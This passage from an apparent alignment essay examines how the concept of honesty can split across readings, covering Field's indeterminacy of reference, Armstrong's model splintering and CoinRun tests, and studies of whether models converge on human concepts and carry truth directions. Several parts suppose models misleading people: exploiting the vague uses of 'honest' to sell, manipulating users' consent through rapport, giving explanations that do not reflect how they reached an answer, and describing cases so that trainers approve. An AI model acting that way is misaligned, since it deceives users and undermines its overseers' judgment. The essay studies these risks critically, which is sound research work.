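Hartry Field's "Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference" (1973) gives a more exact account of what happens when a concept splits. In Newton's physics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same for every observer. In special relativity, no single quantity has both properties. *Relativistic mass*, which grows with speed, gives the momentum when multiplied by velocity, while *proper mass* is the same for every observer. At 30 metres per second the two differ by about five parts in a thousand trillion, so nothing in Newton's practice could have favoured either as the meaning of "mass". At six-tenths of the speed of light, a body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms.

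According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concludes that "mass" as Newtonians used it did not determinately refer to either quantity but partially referred to both. A Newtonian sentence is then true if it is true on both readings of "mass", false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "This body has a mass of one kilogram", said about the fast body, is neither true nor false. When later physicists reserved the word for proper mass, they made its meaning more definite rather than correcting a mistake about which quantity Newton had meant.

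If "honest" works like this, the trainers' word partially refers to literal truthfulness and partially to leaving people with accurate beliefs. The two readings agree on 700 of the 1,000 new cases in the running example. In those cases the word applies as definitely as before, so a model that called a plain lie honest would be wrong. In the other 300, which include answers like Mary's, "this answer is honest" is neither true nor false. A successor that settles on either reading has narrowed the word without losing its referent, although two successors that settle on different readings will act differently in those 300 cases.

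Physicists could choose between the two masses largely for convenience, because the choice doesn't affect how bodies move. But the choice of a reading of honesty determines which sales letters a model will write, and if nobody chooses deliberately, the model will end up with a reading by accident in training.

Field's account fits the running example only if the trainers themselves used "honest" in more than one way. If they always meant accurate belief, the word had a definite reference. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that nothing decides exactly which assumptions belong to the definition of a scientific term, but argues that this imprecision doesn't normally make the term's reference indeterminate. The reference of "honest" might be equally definite in most of its uses, but a model under pressure to sell has a reason to look for the uses where it isn't.

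### Could honesty have a hidden nature?

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a rival account of reference in the 1970s. In their view, people attach a word such as "gold" to samples, later speakers inherit the word, and it always refers to whatever shares the samples' underlying nature. If Archimedes had called a different metal gold because no test of his day could tell the two apart, he would have been wrong, even though nobody then could have shown why. On this account, Waismann's radiating substance requires no decision, because it either has the atomic structure of gold or doesn't.

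This account, if applied to honesty, would support the hope that a value improves as the model learns. The trainers' dialogues would serve as samples, and "honest" would mean whatever underlying property the honest ones share. A capable model might find that property before its trainers did, and its verdict on Mary would be a discovery about what they had meant.

But samples have many things in common. A gold nugget is also a metal and a solid, so something besides the nugget has to determine whether the word refers to gold, metal or solids. Similarly, the 980 dialogues on which the readings agree illustrate both equally well. Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, uses the biological concept of homology to argue that this account is incomplete even for natural kinds. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, addresses the objection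 that the account makes reference too easy because it cannot explain how a term could fail to refer. Hao's remedy is to add a description of what the thing causes under stated experimental conditions. This description can stay true when the theory changes.

Philosophers also disagree about whether words for natural kinds keep their referents. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought that a change of theory could change what such words refer to. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* examines his dispute with Putnam and concludes that such a change is possible, but that proponents of reference change have not conclusively established their thesis.

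Putnam's example of jade may suit honesty better than gold does. "Jade" turned out to cover two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people kept using the word for both. If psychologists found that flat lies depend on one mental process and misleading truths on another, John would probably resent Mary's answer just as much. People defer to chemists about what is gold, but they have no comparable authority on honesty, and they probably wouldn't drop a complaint because the behaviour fell outside some underlying kind. Honesty may well have a core that any capable mind would recognise, but that wouldn't settle what to say about Mary or the two copies.

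### When a reward splinters

Stuart Armstrong has tried to make this a problem engineers can work on. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes *model splintering* as what happens when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to observe and coincided with everything else that mattered, such as permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay. Surgeons then learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing multiple deaths.

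In Armstrong's formal version, a model has a set of features, a set of environments where it applies, and probabilities for predicting some features from others. A simple model of a gas might have the features pressure, volume and temperature, linked by the ideal gas law. A better model also distinguishes types of molecule. It *refines* the simple model if it covers every environment the simple one does, perhaps dividing one into several, and predicts at least as well in those environments.

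A reward defined on the old features now needs a version defined on the new ones that gives every old case its old score. The reward has survived if there is only one natural version that does this, or if all such versions agree, but it has splintered if several of them disagree about cases that actually occur.

Suppose an early model knows only straight answers, which earn 1, and lies, which earn 0. The refined model records whether an answer states a truth (T) and whether the speaker means to leave an accurate belief (B). A new reward can mix the two features in any proportion *a* between 0 and 1:

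| Case | T | B | Old reward | New reward, *a*T + (1 − *a*)B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary lie | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mary's answer | 1 | 0 | none | *a* |
| The servant's "not at home" | 0 | 1 | none | 1 − *a* |

Every value of *a* reproduces the old rewards perfectly, so Mary's answer can earn any reward from 0 to 1. The old rewards give no reason to prefer one number to another.

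New features alone cause no problem. If no speaker ever misled anyone with a true statement, the model could learn to recognise misleading truths and every version of the reward would still agree in practice. A model's surroundings can also change without its ontology changing, as when it encounters misleading truths in a new job but has learned no new distinction. Armstrong treats all these changes as one continuum, from a car in a new colour to the overthrow of a physical theory.

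He adds that physics usually leaves only one serious successor to an old concept. Temperature is a partial exception, since the old idea of a hot day led to both the physicist's quantity and the study of how warmth feels. He doesn't believe that human values have a true essence to be found at the end of the process, but he thinks people have often extended them fairly well. His favourite example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which followed from the writers' words even though it contradicted their intentions.

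### Extending a concept on purpose

Armstrong calls carrying a concept safely across such a break *concept extrapolation*. The practical method resembles one that *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) proposed for image and text classifiers. A system first learns several hypotheses that all fit its labelled data but make different predictions about new data. It then uses a little extra information, such as a few new labels, to choose among them.

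The new data can be useful in the first stage even without labels. Armstrong describes a set of images in which each "zero" shows one 0 above another and each "one" shows a 1 above another. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but every curve in either digit would also distinguish the classes. New images with a 0 above a 1 show that the upper and lower digits are the features worth separating. Similarly, sales letters that are true but misleading could show that being true and not misleading are features worth separating in honesty.

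Once a system has candidate readings, it can ask people which one they meant. Armstrong calls this a stopgap for current systems and does not expect it to work for AIs much more capable than people. Another option is to act conservatively, favouring acts that score reasonably well on every reading. One such rule adds the natural logarithms of the scores:

log(R₁) + log(R₂)

Let R₁ be an answer's score for literal truth and R₂ its score for leaving the reader with an accurate belief. The rule adds the natural logarithms of the two scores. A plain true answer that scores 0.9 on both gets about −0.21, while a true but misleading answer that scores 1.0 on R₁ and 0.1 on R₂ gets about −2.30. The rule therefore ranks the plain answer well above the misleading one, although nobody has told the model which reading of honesty is correct.

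A simple average would also rank the plain answer first here, but it penalizes a very low score less. A vague answer that scores 0.5 on both readings has an average of 0.5, below the misleading answer's 0.55, but its sum of logarithms is −1.39, well above the misleading answer's −2.30. Under the logarithmic rule, doubling every score on one reading also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the two readings don't need a common unit. But each scale must have a meaningful zero, because adding 1 to every score for accurate belief would move the misleading answer above the vague one.

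The rule penalizes polite untruths as severely as misleading truths. If the servant's "Madam is not at home" scores 0.1 for literal truth and 1.0 for accurate belief, it also gets −2.30. A model following the rule would look for something like "Madam cannot see you today", which scores well on both readings and so gets only a small penalty.

### Where the conservative rule fails

A model that is cautious across a list of readings can still violate a reading that isn't on the list. Suppose the list includes literal truth and "what the labellers will call honest", but not accurate belief. A skilfully misleading letter might score 1.0 and 0.95 on those two readings, for a total of −0.05, and beat the plain letter at −0.21. Armstrong thinks it is harder to get the right reading onto the list than to choose it afterwards. If an AI were undecided between making people happy and making videos of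 happy people, he would consider most of the problem solved.

Including too many readings causes a different problem, because a single eccentric reading can come close to ruling out an act that does well on all the others. Suppose a plain answer scores 0.9 on each of 19 sensible readings, and an evasive answer scores 0.75. The natural logarithms of the scores add up to −2.00 for the plain answer and −5.47 for the evasive one, so the plain answer wins. Now add an eccentric reading on which the plain answer scores 0.01 and the evasive one still scores 0.75. The totals become −6.61 and −5.75, and the evasive answer wins.

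Readings can also conflict so sharply that hardly any option is acceptable on all of them. Suppose an agent like those in *Trilemma* has promised to keep a reason secret, and withholding it is dishonest on one reading of honesty while breaking the promise is dishonest on another. If disclosure and silence each score 1.0 on one reading and 0.01 on the other, both get −4.61, and the rule favors neither. A model that followed the rule might give a weak, noncommittal reply to every difficult question.

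Armstrong calls the conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method" and concedes that it doesn't really work for values that are strictly opposed. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a related problem. Any value has a deviant extension that matches it exactly until some irrelevant event, such as the Bitcoin blockchain reaching a certain length, and then reverses. Averaging a value with its reversed version leaves nothing. Armstrong replied that people don't expect their values to reverse for no reason, and that a system could learn this about them, penalize strange extensions for their complexity, and let many of them cancel out. These are sensible reasons to ignore strange extensions, but they don't help with Mary, because both readings of honesty are simple and plenty of people would endorse either.

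### A test in a platform game

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, tested the approach on CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent that has always found the coin at the right-hand end of a level may learn to run right and ignore coins placed elsewhere. The goals "get the coin" and "go right" fit its training equally well, much as the two readings of honesty both nearly fit the trainers' labels.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained an ordinary agent on levels of the game *CoinRun* in which the coin was always at the right. In 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins, it reached the coin 59.13 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 55.50 per cent of a crude program that just kept moving right. Their own agent used a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It explored 50 of the new levels without any reward and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded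 to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A "prudent" version pursued the average of the two and reached the coin 65.42 per cent of the time. In another version, a person looked at two pictures, one typical of each goal, and picked the correct one. After this single choice and some further practice, the agent reached the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

The result shows that a system can find both readings of an ambiguous goal and that very little human help may then make a large difference. The evidence is modest, though, because the company was testing its own proprietary method, the ordinary agent got no practice in the new levels, and the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The prudent agent could also often compromise easily by collecting the coin and then going right. It used an average, so the experiment did not test the logarithmic rule.

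Later work made the wider family of methods look fragile. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines a "spurious ratio", the share of cases in which a wrong hypothesis agrees with the right one. If the trainers meant accurate belief, the literal reading has a ratio of 0.98 in training and 0.70 afterwards. In tests on standard image collections, accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points when the second-best learning algorithm replaced the best one, and which algorithm was best depended on the unlabelled data the system had. The paper also reports that generating more hypotheses did not solve these problems. The study did not test ACE.

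Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) develop the method further in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, which concentrates on cases where the misleading feature and the intended one always occur together in training. They accept that the correct generalisation is "fundamentally underspecified" in these cases and propose that a system learn a set of concepts instead of committing to one. This is close to Field's diagnosis of "mass". The method finds the alternatives, but choosing between them requires something else.

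### Concepts that deployment changes

An AI system may help cause the split its trainers failed to foresee. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that any fixed statement of values will eventually stop fitting the world that a capable system creates by operating in it. For example, once millions of people write with AI, it becomes an open question whether presenting generated text as one's own is honest.

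His most detailed example is consent. Developers train an assistant to get a user's explicit approval before taking any serious step. Over time the assistant becomes part of the user's daily life and builds emotional rapport, because trusting users are easier to assist. The user now approves things he would once have refused. Consent has forked into explicit approval and a choice free from manipulation, and the assistant may have only the first. Spizzirri thinks "transparency" forks similarly when a system learns to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer.

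Spizzirri overstates his case when he says that these distinctions did not exist when developers wrote down the values. Courts have long set aside agreements that someone obtained by exploiting a relationship of trust, and people gave explanations that misdescribed their real reasons well before computers existed. Deployment plausibly makes a rare distinction common, as with the two readings of honesty in the running example. This is still a serious problem, because labels collected while a distinction was rare contain little information about it.

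The obvious remedy is to keep updating the labels and principles. Spizzirri agrees with this direction, but objects that each update produces another fixed target, and that people giving feedback still use the old vocabulary. The second objection seems too strong. Franklin and colleagues point out that parliaments do much of their work by clarifying concepts when new situations arise, and trainers who learn to ask whether an explanation is faithful can start rating explanations for faithfulness. Spizzirri would prefer values that an AI forms and revises as it continues to interact with people, but he leaves open whether anyone can build such a system.

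### Extending honesty as people would endorse

Even if past use of a concept doesn't settle a new case, some decisions about it can be better than others. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that there may often be no objectively correct way to extend a concept, but that people may still care a great deal how an AI does it. They may want it done their own way without being able to say what that way is. Carlsmith therefore wants AIs to reason about new cases in ways people would endorse on reflection.

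Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to do this. Getting them to do it is harder, and training for it is difficult to check because a verdict on Mary has no later outcome to compare it with, as a forecast does. He suggests training on good examples of people applying a concept to a new case during real work, and studying how AIs change their principles when given a chance to reflect. He recognises that reflection could also lead an AI to give up honesty, which is close to Ngo's worry about systematisation.

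According to Carlsmith, an AI might have a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and extend it in a slightly inhuman way, yet still be honest in the cases that matter. He thinks this is more likely if the AI uses honesty to regulate its conduct without trying to be as honest as possible, because maximising a concept tends to push the AI towards strange cases. Some borderline cases also matter less because they are borderline. For example, someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive.

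Manipulation is his main exception, and he suspects that honesty raises similar problems. A capable AI may be able to predict how a person will respond to each of many possible wordings, and do so better than any parent or advertiser ever has. Asking people what counts as manipulation may not work, because the case may be too complicated for them to understand or there may be no time. Worse, the AI may foresee that one description of the case will lead a person to approve and another will lead her to object. A model that asks its trainers whether a sales letter is honest has the same difficulty, because it has to describe the letter to them. Some accurate descriptions will make the letter sound better than others, so the quality of the trainers' decision depends on how honest the model already is.

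## Whether more capable models keep human concepts

If AI systems tend to abandon human concepts as they become more capable, their internal representations of the world should grow less like ours. If capable minds converge, those representations should grow more like each other and, for most concepts, more like ours. Researchers have measured the similarity between models and between models and people, mostly using photographs and common words. None of the studies below tested the concept of honesty.

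### How alike networks are to one another

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called the input's *representation*, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Two networks can use different numbers for the same inputs and still arrange the points similarly. Huh and colleagues gave photographs to image networks and the photographs' captions to language models, then checked whether photographs that lay close together in one network had captions that lay close together in the other. The match improved as the language models became more capable. The paper proposes that networks converge on a single statistical model of the reality behind both photographs and captions.

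Two years later, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the size of the networks had inflated some of the scores. One cause is width, which is how many numbers each representation contains. The comparison used 1,024 pairs of images and texts, and the widest representations contained about eight times that many numbers. At that width, two unrelated representations resemble each other somewhat by chance. On the most common measures, this chance resemblance grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of test items.

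Depth is the other cause. A network processes its input in a series of layers. Researchers don't know beforehand which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers allow 144 comparisons, while two of 40 layers allow 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance scores will on average be higher than the best of 144. Larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects raise their scores.

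Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling. They reassigned the texts to the images at random, which destroys any real relationship, and computed the best match again with the same shuffle applied to every layer. After many shuffles they had a threshold, τ, that a pair of unrelated networks of the same size would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. They made that threshold the new zero:

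calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

Any score below the threshold counts as zero. Suppose a pair of small networks scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, while a pair of large networks scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. The large networks look more alike before calibration, but their calibrated score is only 0.09, compared with 0.22 for the small ones.

With this correction, Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison on 204 pairs of an image network and a language model. The trend weakened considerably for measures of *global* similarity, which use the pattern of similarities among all the items at once. For the standard measure of this kind, centred kernel alignment, the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Much of the original result was clearly due to size, but Gröger and colleagues overstate this a little when they write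 that the convergence "largely disappears", since a correlation of 0.45 remains.

The networks still agreed on which items were neighbours after the correction. To measure this agreement, a researcher lists each item's ten nearest neighbours in each of two networks and counts how many items the two lists share. Chance alone would give an overlap of 10 in 1,023, or about 1 per cent, however wide the networks are. The correlation between this overlap and capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. However, the networks did not agree on how *far* each item was from its neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with networks that process video.

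### Structure without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) disputes one part of this conclusion. It points out that the neighbour measure in the earlier comparison was local and ignored distances, while the measures that failed were global and depended on distances. Either difference might have caused the failure.

To separate them, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they joined all 1,024 points into one network with no loops and the shortest possible total length, which takes 1,023 links. They then calculated the share of links that two models have in common. After the same correction for size, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with capability. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends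 beyond local neighbourhoods.

The new measure may be less global than it sounds. The shortest network connecting all the points always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and a single link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two points. At least 512 of the 1,023 links therefore join nearest neighbours. This overlap may largely explain why the local and global scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

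You and colleagues are more convincing about distances. They kept the same shared links but gave each one a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ is now a tolerance that the researchers choose. If one model puts two items 10 per cent farther apart than the other does, the link keeps a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, but only 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. Across the model pairs, the average local agreement fell to 85.6, 39.2 and 5.8 per cent of its original value at these three settings, and global agreement fell almost identically. Some fall was inevitable, because a stricter test always lowers the score, but the advantage of the more capable models also shrank as the test became stricter. Greater capability seems to increase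 agreement about which items belong near each other much more than agreement about the exact distances between them.

This matters for honesty because two models could have the same ten nearest neighbours for Mary's answer, all of them true but misleading, while one model places the whole group closer to plain lies and the other places it closer to plain truths. If training a model to avoid plain lies also makes it avoid other answers, more strongly the closer they are to plain lies, the first model would avoid Mary's answer and the second might give it.

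The evidence also has limits that correcting for size can't remove. The language models, from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, are several generations old and were better than people at few things. People also wrote the text that those models learned from and took the photographs that the image networks learned from. Some of the convergence could therefore be towards the human way of dividing up the world, which is not quite what Huh and colleagues claimed. That would matter little to trainers, who want models to keep human concepts, but it would make the result weaker evidence about minds that learn in other ways.

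### How alike models are to people

Psychologists have long mapped human concepts by showing people three things at a time and asking which is the odd one out. They use the answers to build a map that places similar things close together. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with a human map built from 4.7 million such judgements by 12,340 people. Studdiford and colleagues asked 77 openly available models which of two objects was more like a third, using a set of 128 objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. Each model answered 35,000 times. They built a map from each model's answers, then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible. A model's score was the share of the variation in the human map that its own map explained.

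Larger models had more human-like maps, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and score, but size explained nothing further once Studdiford and colleagues accounted for the models' other features. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Post-training may change how a model arranges its concepts as well as how it uses them. Alternatively, untuned models may fail to answer the question properly more often, which would make their maps noisier. The scores correlated with results on a separate test of following instructions (0.68), so the second explanation probably accounts for some of the effect.

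At the top of the range, greater capability didn't guarantee a closer match. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scores over 90 on a demanding reasoning benchmark, had a less human-like map than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. FastText, a far smaller and older kind of system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did notably well. GPT-5.4 was the only frontier model in the comparison, so its result could be an early sign of departure from human concepts, or it could just as easily come from something particular to that model, such as the style in which OpenAI trained it to answer.

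The likeness also varied across concepts. Models matched people better on objects that are typical of their category, and worse on words with several meanings. They also did better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. Repeating the main analysis with 213 emotion words gave broadly similar results about which features of a model matter, so the method isn't limited to physical objects. But if typical cases match best, a high average score is weak evidence about unusual ones. Mary's answer is an unusual case compared with a plain lie told for money, and it may not be a lie at all. People also use "honest" in more than one way, so models may match them less well on that word.

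### Where the likeness is weakest

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, June 2026) examines which parts of meaning models share with people. The study used 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs from a set of stories. Twenty people rated each word on ten dimensions of meaning, including space, time, causality and emotion. Five language models rated the same words: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the study ranked in that order of size. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the order relies on outside estimates and is better read as a rough ranking of capability.

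Higher-ranked models gave more human-like ratings on eight of the ten dimensions. The exceptions were emotion and *animacy*, which is how strongly a word relates to living things and agency. A flat trend alone doesn't prove that a gap exists, since a model that already matches people closely has little room to improve. But a second comparison by Hong and colleagues suggests that the gap is real.

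In that comparison they recorded the brain activity of one person telling the stories and of 22 others listening to the recordings. They used the word ratings to estimate how the speaker's brain responded to each dimension of meaning, then used those estimates to predict the listeners' brain activity. The models' ratings predicted that activity about as well overall as the human ratings did. Of the ten dimensions, though, animacy lay farthest from the human pattern, and emotion overlapped least with what the human ratings explained. Neither emotion nor causality overlapped more in the larger models.

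Hong and colleagues also list *socialness*, how strongly a word relates to social interaction and norms, among the largest differences. Unlike emotion, socialness became more human-like with model size in both comparisons. They suspect that text alone cannot teach everything people learn from having bodies and living among others. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, and the models differed in training as well as size. A test would need models that differ only in whether they learned from more than text. Earlier studies that Hong and colleagues cite found that training on images brought models' concepts closer to people's. Studdiford and colleagues found no such benefit, and even a disadvantage after controlling for other features, although few of their models had learned from images.

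These exceptions matter because honesty depends on the parts of meaning where the match is weakest. Whether Mary was honest depends on what she wanted John to believe, and whether the servant at the door was honest depends on a social convention. A model whose concept of honesty was human-like about time and place but less so about agency would probably judge ordinary lies correctly and misjudge cases like these two.

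Still, the study measured ratings of single words out of context. A model can rate "father" oddly for animacy but reason well about what a father intends. The most capable model in the study, GPT-4.1, is also much less capable than today's systems. The result is a reason to test models' concepts of intention and deception directly, but it is not evidence that models already misjudge them.

If Hong and colleagues had compared only the overall predictions, which were equal, they would have found no difference between the models and people. The label scores in the running example similarly hid the difference between two readings of honesty.

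### Priorities that match in outline

A model might keep a human concept but weight it differently than people do. In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) asked 75 models and 376 people in the United States to rate, from 0 to 10, how important various qualities are in an AI. The qualities fell under six themes, five of them widely popular, such as ethics and performance. The sixth was agency, meaning here that an AI sets its own goals. For each model, they multiplied the correlation between its ratings and the average human ratings by a measure of how close the two sets of ratings were in size, after adjusting for how generously each rated overall.

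Most models followed the pattern of the human ratings but exaggerated the differences between themes. Averaged over all the models, the five popular themes scored 9.3 and agency 1.8, a gap of 7.5 points. People gave them 7.1 and 3.6, a gap of 3.5. Even in the quarter of models with the lowest overall scores, the average correlation with people was 0.93, so their low scores came almost entirely from exaggeration. Lau and colleagues write that larger models generally exaggerated more, but found that how closely a model matched people did not depend reliably on its size or release date. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, matched people most closely, and GPT-5 was near the bottom.

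The high correlations deserve some suspicion because one theme, agency, produces nearly all of the agreement. The average ratings of models and people have a correlation of 0.98 across all six themes, but only 0.04 when agency is left out. People put the ability to adapt first, while models put ethics first. The two sets of ratings agree that an AI shouldn't set its own goals, but on average they agree on little else. Here too, the large difference between agency and the other themes hides how little the two profiles match on themes with closer ratings.

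The two groups also answered slightly different questions, since people answered as users of AI and the models as AIs. Lau and colleagues stress that the ratings record what a model states when asked, which may differ from what it does. None of the six themes was honesty alone. For a trained value, the study suggests only that a familiar pattern of concern can survive in exaggerated form. A model with an exaggerated aversion to falsehood might condemn the servant along with the swindler, even if, like people, it ranked the swindler as worse.

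### A superhuman chess player

All these networks learned from human material, and few of them are much better than people at the task researchers used to compare them. By contrast, AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from only the rules and games against itself, and became much stronger than any human player. It is therefore a good system for testing whether highly skilled models lose human concepts.

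In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's neural network for chess concepts that people use. They used *probes*, simple statistical models that try to predict a property of a chess position from the network's activity. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, a chess program whose makers hand-coded human chess knowledge into it. The researchers applied the probes to each layer at many stages of training.

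Researchers could read many human concepts from the neural network of the chess program AlphaZero, including whether a king was in check, whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and how serious the threats on the board were. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it could not have copied these concepts. The network generally came to represent them as it learned to play well. This is some of the best evidence that capable models converge on human concepts, because the program shared only the rules and the aim of winning with human players.

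Beginners learn early to count *material*, the total value of the pieces each side has. Late in training, the probes predicted the material score less accurately from the network's later layers. Those layers are closest to the choice of a move, so perhaps a plain count of the pieces fell into disuse there once the network had a better way to judge positions. Or the later layers may still use material in some form that a simple probe cannot pick up.

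AlphaZero also used concepts unfamiliar to human players. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns of internal activity that distinguished the program's preferred lines of play from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than the games of strong human players, and only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's answers, all four did better on new positions.

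With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. The researchers also dropped every concept that the weaker program could not learn, which removed those that would have been hardest to pass on, so the result can't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's ideas. It does show that a concept can be new to the best human players without being wholly alien to them. The network also held human concepts alongside the new ones, which is closer to what Ngo expects of capable systems than to new concepts replacing human ones outright.

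How far this carries over to language models is uncertain. A language model is pretrained to predict what people write, so human concepts are useful to it from the start, including many that wouldn't help it win a board game. It should therefore keep more of them than AlphaZero did. On the other hand, the rules of chess define check, while no rule of nature defines a lie. AlphaZero also never had to do what people meant. Its only task was to win, so it had no reason to keep counting material if something else won more games.

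The later stages of a language model's training can be more like AlphaZero's, when developers reward the model for finishing a task however it gets there. Studdiford and colleagues compared versions from several stages of training in the few model families that had published them. Learning from examples and from preferences between answers made the models' maps of objects more human-like. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards had less effect and didn't make the maps noticeably less human-like. This is limited evidence, because very few models were available and the test covered only everyday objects.

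### What each view may claim

None of these results suggests that more capable models end up with no concepts corresponding to ours, so that version of pessimism has little support so far. Its defenders can fairly say that no study has examined a system that surpasses people in general ability by as much as AlphaZero does in chess. Their main claim was also about which concepts an AI uses to plan, and the material score result in AlphaZero is weak evidence that a very capable system can come to rely less on a human concept.

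The evidence for convergence is stronger than when Huh and colleagues wrote, because the finding that networks agree about which items are neighbours has survived a serious attempt to explain it away. The evidence supports the claims that different networks tend to group the same things together and that AlphaZero arrived at some human ideas without any human examples. It doesn't yet show that the exact boundaries of concepts match. The studies also don't check whether the conditions of the natural latents theorem hold, so a high similarity score doesn't show that the theorem's guarantee applies.

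The evidence gives less support to the hopeful view that a value improves along with its concept. More capable models matched people better on many dimensions of meaning, but not all, and the ratings of what matters in an AI did not reliably improve. None of the studies followed a trained value while the underlying concept changed. The view that new cases call for a decision fits the evidence well, since the match was weakest for unusual items and ambiguous words. But those may simply be the cases on which people themselves differ most, and comparing a model with an average person can't show whether a mismatch is the model's error or reflects a question that people have never settled.

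Even a perfect match wouldn't show what a model's internal states represent. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when she sees a horse in bad light. Correlation alone can't determine whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes inaccurate, or represents dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light and is always accurate. Landau and Keren argue that the similarity scores behind the Platonic hypothesis can't determine what a state represents either, because they only compare patterns of activity. Similarly, a state in a language model that responds to lies could represent lies or whatever people would call a lie, and two models might have the same pattern of activity in either case.

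They suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state and how the state contributes to the system's success or failure at a task. For honesty, a researcher could give a model a sales task in which the most profitable letter is misleading, find the internal state that distinguishes misleading letters from honest ones, and suppress it. If the model then writes misleading letters it would otherwise have avoided, its plans depended on the concept. If the letters stay the same and only its answers to questions about honesty get worse, the model was using the concept to talk about honesty and something else to decide what to write.

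## Whether the internal representation of truth and honesty is stable

A trained aversion to dishonesty can stop matching actual dishonesty if the internal pattern it responds to changes during training or begins to appear in different cases. Researchers have studied such patterns much more for truth than for honesty, and a few have tracked them through conversations and training.

### How a probe finds a direction

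To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects true and false statements, records the list of numbers *h* with which one layer of the model represents each statement (its activations), and fits a weight for every number so that the weighted sum

score = w · h + b

is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers often report a probe's success as its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe gets every pair the wrong way round.

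A successful probe may have learned something other than truth. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warns that a probe trained on one or a few datasets may fit their quirks. But wording alone doesn't explain the best results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes trained on statements containing "larger than" and "smaller than" and tested on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier given only the words scored 0.49, while the probes on two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model both scored 0.97. Results also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer on. On statements containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 labeled true statements false and vice versa. Presumably they had learned whether the words in a statement belong together,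 which "not" doesn't change. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

Even a perfect truth probe would not detect dishonesty. It would pass Mary's answer to John, which was true but dishonest, and flag the referee who honestly repeats his linesmen's mistake. A probe for honest intent needs examples labelled by what the speaker believed and wanted the listener to believe, and those labels are much harder to get for a language model.

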